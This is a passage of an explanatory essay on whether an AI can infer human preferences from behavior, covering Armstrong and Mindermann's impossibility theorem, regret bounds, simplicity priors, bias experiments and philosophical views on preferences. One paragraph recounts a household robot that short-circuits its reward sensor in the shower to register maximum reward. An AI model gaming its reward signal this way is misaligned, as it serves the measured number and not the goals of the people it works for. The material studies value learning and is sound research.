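Reading C comes from reading A by negating both parts. The negative of a planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would have done with the opposite one, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

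(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Every compatible pair therefore has a counterpart that fits the behavior equally well but reverses all the person's goals. According to reading C, Ruth dislikes saving, successfully avoids it on evenings when she is tired, and saves against her own preference whenever she has had enough sleep.

Asking Ruth would not settle the matter, because her policy covers what she says as well as what she does with her money. If she says she wishes she saved more, her answer is one more action to fit. On reading B, we add a state in which a friend asks about her savings, and give a score of 1 to saying that she wishes they were larger. On reading C, giving that answer is something else she would rather not do and does anyway. Both explanations are silly, but they fit everything the observer can record.

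### What a mistaken reading costs

Suppose an assistant takes over Ruth's money for one rested evening and one tired one. *Regret* is the value lost, by a given reward function, through not acting optimally for it. If V(π, R) is the total expected score of policy π by reward function R, and V\*(R) is the highest total that any policy could achieve, then

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

This is the regret of four possible assistants:

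| What the assistant does | A: she wants to save | B: she wants what she does | C: she wants not to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves on both evenings | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies Ruth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spends on both evenings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses what Ruth does | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An assistant that saves on both evenings does perfectly if reading A is right and as badly as possible if reading C is right. Copying Ruth is also risky. It never loses more than 1 in the table, but reading B also has a counterpart in which everything Ruth does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and she always picks the worse option. Under that reward function, copying her loses 2.

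No policy escapes this problem. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have by any reward function:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with unreliable reward signals. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. A person's planner creates the same problem for her assistant, because it comes between the reward function that matters and what the assistant can observe.

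The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. With scores between −1 and 1, the mirror image of R is −R, and a policy that earns a total of V by R earns −V by −R. When we add the two regrets, these totals cancel:

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V\*(R) + V\*(−R) = V\*(R) − Vmin(R)

Here Vmin(R) is the lowest total any policy could get by R, so the right-hand side is the greatest regret any policy could have by R. Two numbers can't both be less than half their sum. Applying this to the R for which the greatest regret is largest gives the bound. In Ruth's table, the figures for A and C add up to 2 in every row, so every assistant has a regret of at least 1 by either A or C.

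Half is also the best that any assistant can guarantee if it assumes nothing about Ruth's rationality. Tossing a coin each evening gives an expected regret of 1 under each of A, B, C and the twin of B. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent doesn't know which of two states is the rewarding one. Its safest course is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value either way.

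In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound itself. The term fairly describes what happens when an assistant commits to the wrong reading, as the one that saves on both evenings does if C is right. But the bound treats every reward function as a serious possibility, including bizarre ones that anyone who knew Ruth would rule out.

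### Why simplicity does not single out the sensible reading

Scientists face a similar problem, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. One reason to ignore most of them is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. In machine learning, giving more weight to simple hypotheses usually removes results like the one about regret, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not remove this one. One reviewer, in the public reviews of the submitted paper (NeurIPS, 2018), pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and called the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

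The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A string of a thousand sevens has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a thousand random digits has high complexity because a program can hardly do better than list them. The complexity of a reading is the length of the shortest program that outputs both its planner and its reward function.

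Anyone who has the policy π can easily construct three readings from it, which the paper calls degenerate:

- The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0). The person wants nothing, since every action scores 0, and her planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.
- The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π). R_π gives 1 to each action the person performs and 0 to every other. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate score. In any state s that action is π(s), so p_g(R_π) = π.
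- The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π). The person wants never to do what she does, and always picks the worst option. This pair is the twin of the greedy one, so it is compatible too.

Ruth's reading B is a greedy pair. An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would conclude that nothing it did with her money could matter to her.

These readings are simple because the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R) needs only a few more instructions to output a degenerate pair instead. One instruction applies p to R, which gives π, and a few more turn π into one of the degenerate pairs. If these added instructions have length at most c, the shortest programs for all three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum length. Similarly, a program that outputs (p, R) needs only an instruction to negate both parts in order to output its twin, (−p, −R), so any sensible reading and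 its opposite are also within c of each other.

The readings of Ruth's behavior illustrate this. Each needs an exception for tiredness. In A and C, the exception is in the planner ("picks the best unless tired" and "picks the worst unless tired"), and in B it is in the reward function ("wants to save unless tired"). Moving the exception from one place to the other barely changes the description's length.

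The argument needs an assumption about programming languages, because the length of a program depends on the language. In a rigged language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible reading of Ruth, while every other reading took millions of characters. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its twin, adds at most c to its length. Ordinary languages should meet this condition for a small c, because the conversions only require a program to apply one function to another, insert a minus sign, or search a list of actions for the one with the highest score. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open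 question. But to build the rigged language, a designer would have to decide beforehand which reading of Ruth was sensible, and simplicity was supposed to be the basis for that decision.

One objection is that a difference within c can still matter. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight, so a reading that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. If negating both parts of a reading takes ten bits, perhaps Occam's razor does favor the sensible reading over its negated twin. Physicists could insert two canceling minus signs into any theory, and nobody thinks this shows that Occam's razor fails in physics.

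In physics, though, it makes no difference which version we choose. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay that accompanies the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the relative probability of this theory and Einstein's, but both give the same predictions. The choice does matter if an AI is going to maximize someone's reward function, because the AI uses that function without the planner it was paired with, and the two minus signs no longer cancel.

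The extra bits are also a poor reason to prefer one twin to the other. Negating a pair twice restores the original, so each twin is the negation of the other, and which is longer depends on the notation. It would be strange if Ruth's wanting to save depended on our programming language having a shorter command for finding a maximum than for finding a minimum.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, which would penalize the greedy planner for running the whole policy again for every action it considers. But the indifferent planner never uses the reward function, so it avoids this delay. The greedy planner can also avoid most of it if it can read the reward function's source code, detect that it merely wraps a policy, and run that policy once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would not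 exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone would not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in the others could still meet this requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof for the measures that count time, but for simplicity measures in general they offer only their judgment that none seems sufficient.

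### Whether sensible readings are more complex

The degenerate readings are close to the minimum complexity, but a sensible reading might be too, and it might even be the minimum. Suppose the shortest program that produces all of Joan's conduct specified her real goals and weaknesses and then combined them. A search through the compatible readings, starting from the simplest, would then find the sensible one first. The degenerate readings would come slightly later, because the shortest way to construct them would be to derive them from the sensible one.

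To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to claim that any sensible reading is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible one. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. They count a reading as sensible if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they note that anyone who could define "sensible" exactly would already have nearly solved the whole problem.

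One argument is that people's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading has to specify how much of a person's offer for a box of chocolates comes from liking chocolate and how much from the irrelevant number, and do the same for every bias in every situation. The indifferent and greedy readings have no bias to measure, and in the anti-greedy reading the bias is the same at every step.

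Another argument is that the policy doesn't contain this information, because judgments about what is rational vary between observers. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. Even the order of questions can affect how people judge their own values. An interpretation of a person's behavior would therefore include information about the interpreter's culture and history as well as about that person.

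The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long studied human rationality without finding a simple procedure for inferring people's goals from their behavior.

These arguments vary in strength. The intricacy of bias shows that sensible readings are complex, but people's conduct is complex too, and the argument depends on how complex the readings are compared with the conduct. The long search without a result is weak evidence. Physicists have not finished their search either, and a short program can be hard to find and impossible to run. For example, "Find the shortest program that produces this conduct, and look at its parts" is a short instruction that nobody could carry out.

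Variation between observers bears more directly on the comparison, because if two people can sensibly read the same policy in different ways, specifying one reading takes extra information. The amount might be small, since about ten bits are enough to pick one reading out of a thousand. The conjecture holds only if the number of sensible readings is enormous. It could well be, if each reading has to specify the strength of hundreds of biases in countless situations, but nobody has counted them.

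A NeurIPS reviewer made a similar complaint about the submitted version, which assumed that the facts about a person's biases remain complex even for someone who knows her policy. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but expected the central claim to hold anyway. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer to raise the paper's score. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which proposes learning from behavior in tasks where the rewards are already known, cites the simplicity result without mentioning that part of it is a conjecture.

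If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor might lead us to sensible readings after all, though Theorem 1, the regret bound and the existence of twins don't depend on the conjecture. Someone who relied on simplicity would then be right about Joan because the correct reading was a few bits simpler than the alternatives, but they couldn't tell from her conduct that the simpler reading was correct.

### Interventions and the assumptions behind them

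Researchers are still working out what behavior can reveal about bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who chooses again and again between slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. She starts with some beliefs about the machines, updates them after each play, and usually plays the machine that seems best. But she may misperceive the results. She registers a win as a win with probability u, and a loss as a win with probability v. A machine that really pays out at rate μ then seems to pay out at the rate

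ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, if u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, machines that pay out 50 and 80 percent of the time seem to the user to pay out 60 and 78 percent of the time. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose machines actually pay out 60 and 78 percent of the time. An observer who sees only which machines she plays can only guess whether she is biased, however long he watches.

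Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. Suppose the user is confident in one machine, and the observer makes it lose many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, but one who explains away her losses will keep playing. The test works because this bias depends on what she already believes. The test can fail for a user who misperceives results at a fixed rate. If she never mistakes a loss for a win (v = 0), the observer learns nothing about her bias from a run of forced losses. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

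This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because the observer in the slot-machine study combines the user's behavior with the assumptions that she wants to win and that she learns in one of two specified ways. Without these assumptions, he couldn't rule out that a user who keeps playing a losing machine is fond of it. A policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense already includes how the user would respond to every intervention, so an experimenter can use interventions to choose between planners on a shortlist, but not to draw up the shortlist.

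### Prediction, charity and normative assumptions

Theorem 1 bears on the standards of interpretation that philosophers have proposed. Dennett favors the most predictive interpretation, but Ruth's readings A, B and C all make the same predictions. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a less artificial example. A person drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Perhaps he would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Or perhaps he really wants heroin, as his behavior after trying it would suggest, and is mistaken in refusing to try it. With a suitable account of his irrationality, each reading fits everything he does.

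*preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes the problem to the purpose of interpretation. Dennett takes the intentional stance toward people to predict them, but an interpretation that is ideal for prediction may be no use to someone who has to find out people's preferences in order to satisfy them. Dennett also lets a short interpretation get some cases wrong, which the formal setting here doesn't allow. "Ruth wants to save and mostly does what she wants" is short and wrong only about evenings when she is tired. But "Ruth wants not to save and mostly does the opposite of what she wants" is nearly as short and wrong about the same evenings. To reject the second interpretation, Dennett has to rely on his further requirement that an interpretation make her reasonably rational.

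Lewis's principles do better. His Rationalization Principle rules out reading C, in which Ruth acts against her own goals whenever she is thinking clearly. Only Charity rules out reading B, because we cannot make sense of a desire to save when rested and spend when tired for no further reason. If it is also common sense that tired people do things they later regret, that leaves reading A.

Armstrong and Mindermann call premises of this kind *normative assumptions*. They are claims about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior, and observation alone can't supply them. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people judge one another's goals and failings all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Two of Ruth's friends might both think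 she lets herself down on tired evenings, even though nothing they have seen favors reading A over B or C. They would agree because they share assumptions about what a person might want and how tiredness affects people.

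## Whether missing evidence means a missing fact

If nothing Ruth's friends have seen favors their view of her, one could go further and say that there was never anything for them to be right about. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A person's complete policy fits readings that give her incompatible goals.
2. Simplicity does not choose among these readings.
3. No other value-neutral evidence chooses among them. (Evidence is value-neutral if an observer can use it without first assuming what is rational or worth wanting.)
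4. So there is no fact about what the person wants apart from a standard of interpretation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first premise and give the second a good deal of support, though part of it is conjecture. Their results don't bear on the third. The observer in their theorem knows the environment and the policy, but nothing about the person's brain, history or experience. They write that normative assumptions "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations", but their proof covers only observations of what the person does.

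The last step is also open to question. Premise 3 could be a claim of underdetermination, meaning that nobody can obtain evidence to choose between the readings. In that case the conclusion doesn't follow. The premise could also mean that all the physical facts about Joan, known and unknown, fit the readings equally well. Anyone who thinks, as Lewis did, that the physical facts settle the mental ones would then have to accept the conclusion. But this premise is much stronger, and a proof about behavior does little to support it.

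### Love or money

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe a case in which evidence from inside a person seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice can call, matching his bet so that they compare cards, or fold and let him take the pot.

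Perhaps Alice wants to win money. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win as much as possible. For this one hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. What she should do also depends on whether she judges Bob's hand by the odds or by his manner:

| | Goes by the odds, expects to win | Goes by Bob's manner, expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Call | Fold |
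| Wants Bob | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. This rules out two of the four combinations, but she could still be after either money or Bob.

Xavier O'Rourke devised the case, and Armstrong first presented it, with different cards, in *Poker example*. Armstrong doubts that watching Alice for longer, or asking her, would necessarily settle the matter. If she mainly wants money, she might still accept Bob as a consolation prize. If she mainly wants Bob, she might have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. People also have strong motives to lie about whom they are attracted to and how they play poker. A commenter adds that Alice may not know what she wants, and that if she ends up with Bob, she will decide that he was what she wanted.

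Armstrong is more optimistic in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. We could usually tell whether a human Alice wanted Bob or money from how she responded to Bob's flirting, what she told her closest friends, or what she did after glimpsing his cards, but only by assuming that she works the way other people do. A "non-human Alice" could want Bob and yet behave, in every situation, exactly like an Alice who wants money. Armstrong considers her a perfectly plausible agent who doesn't fit our model of a human.

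Suppose, then, that we could read the program Alice runs. Armstrong and Mindermann give two possibilities. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call on this hand, but it seems clear that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. If so, premise 3 is false, because facts about Alice's internal workings can support one reading over another even when both fit her action equally well.

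The example is weaker than it seems, however, because the two programs have different policies. With a hopeless hand, the first program folds, while the second ignores the cards and still calls if Bob looks confident. For a proper test, we need two programs that make the same choice with every hand. Imagine a third program that computes a low number from strong cards and a high number from weak ones, and calls if the number is below one half. It always does what the first program does. If the number is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, she wants to lose and judges cards badly. If it is her estimate of her chance of losing, she wants to win and judges them well. Even when we can see the whole program, we still have to decide what the number stands for.

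### What the parts of a mind stand for

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that reading Alice's program reveals her preferences only if its variables mean what their names suggest. This raises the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects a symbol inside a system to something outside it. If Alice were human, the symbols would be in her brain, and nobody has labeled them.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers what could justify labelling part of Alice's program. Suppose that part outputs a number that varies with how confident Bob looks. The number might be an estimate of how good his cards are, but if Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, she could take his confidence as a sign that his cards are poor. Armstrong proposes looking at how the number changes with experience. If Alice adjusts it in the right direction whenever Bob turns over his cards,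 we have a reason to say it estimates the strength of his hand.

We could apply this test to the third program. If Alice wins with strong cards and her number for such hands then goes down, the number looks like an estimate of her chance of losing. Someone who insists that she wants to lose could reply that she also learns backwards. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Armstrong describes a player who does learn backwards. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "Aquatic" to point his teammate Alice to the card "Dolphin". Alice's mental map of how Bob associates words puts "New York" closest to "Aquatic", so she picks that. Each round makes her map worse. From this alone, we could as easily call it a map of what Bob *doesn't* mean and say that she is losing on purpose. But if the map is part of a larger model of Bob, which Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, we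 might say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

Armstrong thinks that if a system has enough internal detail and is well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols will make sense. He is probably right, and this counts against premise 3. An interpretivist can reply that we need a standard of interpretation to decide which interpretations make sense. The reply has some force, since calling a change in Alice's number a correction assumes that she is trying to be accurate. But biologists make similar judgments when they call the heart a pump and its murmur a by-product, and few people conclude there is no fact about what hearts do.

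Even if we could label every part of a brain, we would still have to say which parts were its owner's wants. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests looking for what he calls proto-preferences. People often model a situation in their heads and mark some outcomes in the model as better or worse. Finding these marks would get around the theorem, because two people with the same policy could have different marks. But he grants that taking the marks to correspond to the person's actual preferences is a normative assumption.

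A commenter points out that this involves further choices. If I am modeling you, my brain probably contains your models and your marks as well as mine. When Joan imagines how her mother would feel about Lisbon, something in her brain may mark the move as bad, but the objection is her mother's. Someone also has to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong says they don't, but he counts a person's attitude toward her own reflexes.

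### Evolution and introspection

Evolutionary history seems to be another source of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Natural selection built people's brains, so their history should tell us something about what brains are for. To infer what someone wants from that history, though, we need a principle that connects what a trait evolved to do with what its owner wants. For example, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy. A man who drinks diet cola may want energy and be fooled by the sweetener, or he may want sweetness and get exactly that. The evolutionary history is the same on both readings.

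One such principle treats apparent biases as rational in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss research that might make this possible, but they consider it extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". An interpreter can learn a lot from evolutionary history if they already have a good idea of what evolved creatures tend to want, but they can't get that idea from the history itself.

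Introspection is harder to dismiss. A commenter called Veedrac told Armstrong that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is "factually wrong about the state of the world". Veedrac doesn't seem to have learned of this preference by observing his own behavior.

Other people can learn what someone finds through introspection only from what that person tells them. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong suggests that an AI could treat certain statements as roughly true reports of what a person thinks, but it would need a way to identify those statements. A sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer is more likely to be truthful than an employee who fears for her job and is speaking in front of the whole office. We know this partly from introspection and our models of other people, so choosing the evidence already involves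 interpretation.

This is a good reply about testimony, but Veedrac's awareness of his own preference doesn't depend on anyone trusting his report. His example is extreme, though. If Joan examines her own feelings, she may notice excitement when a letter arrives from Lisbon and dread when she has to sign. The first friend will say the dread stops her from getting what she wants, and the second will say it shows she never wanted to go. Joan knows what both feelings are like and can still wonder which friend is right.

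Premise 3 is therefore implausible as a claim about every reading, because evidence beyond behavior gives us good reason to reject the idea that Veedrac secretly wants agony. The premise is more plausible when both readings describe a recognizable kind of person, as in Joan's case. If it is limited to such cases, the argument could show that *some* of what people want depends on a standard of interpretation, but showing that all of it does would take a separate argument.

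### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong nevertheless drew the general conclusion in August 2019, writing in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that "Agent A has preferences R" is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that we choose for some purpose. He adapted Dennett's intentional stance into what he calls the preference stance, in which we treat something as having preferences that it may pursue badly, so that we can satisfy them and not just predict its behavior.

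Even if preferences are only an interpretation, other people's often seem obvious. Armstrong attributes this to what he calls our empathy machine, our evolved ability to model things as if they were human. People once applied it to the weather and concluded that gods controlled it. "Thor is angry" is an easy thought for us, but to anyone without a human mind to model gods with, a theory of angry gods is far more complex than electromagnetism. We find it equally easy to see one another as flawed people pursuing sensible goals. Armstrong says an AI without this machinery could predict human behavior perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong.

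*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* gives another reason why an AI that predicts people well might not find their values. Values appear only in descriptions of people that are more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. If engineers score an AI only on its predictions, its training will favor more detailed descriptions. Missing someone's values matters when circumstances change. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep her organs as they are may make all the same choices. If doctors could replace every organ with a better machine, the first might gladly accept and the second would refuse. A commenter objects that an AI that understood the details could express people's values in those terms. It could, but it would have to know which of the many patterns in the details to treat as values.

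These points support Armstrong's distinction between predicting people and satisfying them. They don't show that preferences aren't facts, because something other than predictive success might make one reading correct. Explaining why preferences *feel* like facts doesn't show this either, since we would expect them to feel that way if they were facts. A realist could even cite the empathy machine as evidence. Armstrong says that the success of empathy is "a fact about you (and me), not about the world", but you and I are part of the world. When I correctly predict Joan by imagining what I would want in her place, the likely reason is that something in her plays the role that my desires play in me.

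### Veedrac's objection

Armstrong's post responded to Veedrac's comment on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. Veedrac accepts that simplicity can't distinguish a reading (p, R) from its twin (−p, −R), but doubts that what is true of the complexity of these descriptions is also true of the people they describe.

Veedrac imagines a chess program that scores each possible outcome and chooses the move with the highest score. If we reversed the sign of every score and had the program choose the lowest-scoring move instead, it would be anti-rational in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. But suppose we run this second program on a computer that uses the opposite code for plus and minus. The same wires are active, in the same pattern, as when the first program runs on an ordinary computer. Veedrac concludes that the difference between rational and anti-rational is in our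 model of the machine and not in the machine.

He makes a similar point about temperature. A scale that gives hotter things higher numbers is as simple as one that gives them lower numbers. Someone who didn't know which scale we were using couldn't heat a room by maximizing the number. But some rooms are still hotter than others. In Veedrac's view, a reward function is like the number on the scale, and what matters is the actual preference.

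Real things can also differ in complexity even when their descriptions are equally complex. A program that goes down a map of a mountain is about as simple as one that goes up the inverted map. But a boulder can roll down a real mountain by itself, while nothing as simple as a boulder will climb an upside-down one. Veedrac suspects that happiness and misery differ in the same way. If misery really is bad, and people avoid it for that reason, then a person who competently seeks good things may be simpler than one who seeks bad things and always fails.

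Armstrong replied that preferences don't exist in the physical world, so he couldn't see what Veedrac was comparing. We might be avoiding misery by accident while trying to avoid its opposite. This reply assumes that preferences are only interpretations, which is what Veedrac was questioning. But Veedrac's argument has a gap where he relies on conscious experience, because he says it is a mystery why evolution gave us bad feelings about the things we avoid and not about the things we seek.

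Realists can avoid the mystery if they accept something like Lewis's theory, which identifies a desire by its typical causal role. On that theory, a state that always led everyone to avoid something would be a desire to avoid it. This rules out the reading on which people always do what they least want, because that reading misuses the word "want". It doesn't settle the disagreement between Joan's friends, since people who typically act on a desire can still lose their nerve.

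### What a normative assumption is

Armstrong could answer that the meaning of "want" is itself a standard of interpretation. His *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* compares building a system that recognizes photos of dogs with building one that recognizes clickbait, meaning posts that people are likely to click on but don't really want to see. In both cases, programmers label examples, train the system, correct its errors and check the results. Armstrong says that the labels for dogs approximate a more or less objective definition, but that clickbait has no such definition because it depends on what people want. The programmers therefore have to use their own assumptions at every stage, and they may be adding assumptions about users even when they think they are only fixing bugs.

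A realist would say that clickbait and dogs are more alike than this. *Rationality, preferences, and utility theory*, a chapter on preferences in economics, describes preferences as subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. If that is right, a normative assumption is a fallible guide to a hidden fact. The programmers might assume that people don't really want to see a post if they close it within three seconds. This could be false of a user who enjoys glancing at silly headlines, even if every programmer and every other user agreed with it.

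For an interpretivist, the right normative assumptions are part of what it means to want something. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says that the assumptions people use to judge one another's values "form part of a definition of human values". On this view, an AI can't simply learn human values, because they aren't out there to be learned, but it can learn how people model one another's values. A commenter objected that he might be wrong about what someone actually valued, and that an AI that copied his way of judging would repeat his mistake. Armstrong asked what "actually" meant. The commenter suggested that a person's actual values were the ones he would attribute to her given plenty of time and information, but said this definition works only sometimes.

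An interpretivist can accept that suggestion, since it defines a person's values by what a better-informed interpreter would conclude. So interpretivists can also say that the programmers are wrong about the user who likes silly headlines, because the programmers would change their minds if they knew more about him. Interpretivists disagree with realists about cases where there is nothing more to know. Suppose we know every other fact about Ruth, and every assumption that survives reflection favors the reading on which she wants to save. A realist thinks that reading could still be false, while an interpretivist thinks nothing is left that could make it false.

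The two views also differ on where the extra information in a reading comes from. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her complete policy, and that normative assumptions supply the difference. A realist will say the missing information is about Ruth and stored somewhere in her, so an assumption supplies it only if the assumption is true of her. On the interpretivist view, at least some of it comes from the standard we apply to her.

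Armstrong expects that if we met aliens, we would judge their motives in ways they thought incorrect, and they would do the same to us. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, this would happen "no matter how much information either of us had". A realist can agree with the prediction and say that one species, or both, would be mistaken. An interpretivist might say that humans and aliens have different standards, and that ours determines whether Ruth *wants* to save, because "want" is our word. But that answer works only if people share a standard, and two people who know Joan well disagree about her.

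## Experiments on whether preferences exist before they are asked for

Joan's friends both assume that she already had a preference about Lisbon when the first offer came, and that her choices either express or distort it. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption about people in general for more than fifty years, using small bets, household goods, unpleasant noises and photographs.

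The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives several reasons why a person can fail to rank two options. She may have a ranking that she hasn't yet discovered. It may be undetermined which ranking she will form when she has to decide. Or she may be unable to compare the options, as many people would be if they had to choose between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. Her choices can distort a ranking only in the first case, because only there does she already have one.

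### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one he chose.

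Most of them did not. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 asked a higher price for the riskier one. These are the combined results for six pairs:

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, and 65 percent never called a preference slight. This shows that the students were not just indifferent between the bets.

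Perhaps each student had one true ranking and sometimes made a careless mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea with some algebra. Let *p* be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet. Suppose he makes random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If a, b, c and d are the four shares in the table, reading across the rows, the two error rates cancel out and

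p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

For these students, the right-hand side is 0.295. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits the data. Even at one half, the nearest value, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but one was about 14 times as common as the other.

The reversals persisted when real money was at stake. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash, after making each choice and naming each price three times. Six of them always reversed when they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student chose the safer bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the riskier one. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer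 one he preferred, and buy that back for 400. She would then have both bets again and 150 of his points, and could start over. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this "money pump", and two insisted that their answers showed their true feelings.

In a 1979 study, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals but reproduced it with real payments. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that the reversals largely disappeared after an experimenter had run a money pump on people a few times, using their inconsistent preferences to make trades that lost them money.

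Lichtenstein and Slovic think people choose and price in different ways. People pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually not enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. Results from 49 further pairs of bets support this. The size of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and the size of the prizes affected only the prices they set.

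These results rule out a fixed ranking with random errors, but not a fixed ranking that one of the two procedures systematically distorts. The student in the transcript may really prefer the safer bet and overprice the other because he focuses on the 1,600 points it could win him. Or he may value the riskier bet more and lose his nerve when he sees the two side by side. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, we can fit either reward function to his behavior by adjusting the planner. What he said after being argued with doesn't help much in deciding between them, since by then he was trying to make his answers consistent.

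### Prices that follow a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers would lead to real purchases, so the students had a reason to be truthful. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth of the class would pay up to $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay up to $16.

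Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people have a range of acceptable prices in mind rather than an exact price. Suppose a student would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one, and her number ends in 25. Since $25 is within her range for the ordinary wine, she could answer either way, and for whatever reason she says she would pay it. From then on she knows that the ordinary wine is worth at least $25 to her and that the better wine must be worth more. Her later answers are consistent because she remembers the earlier ones.

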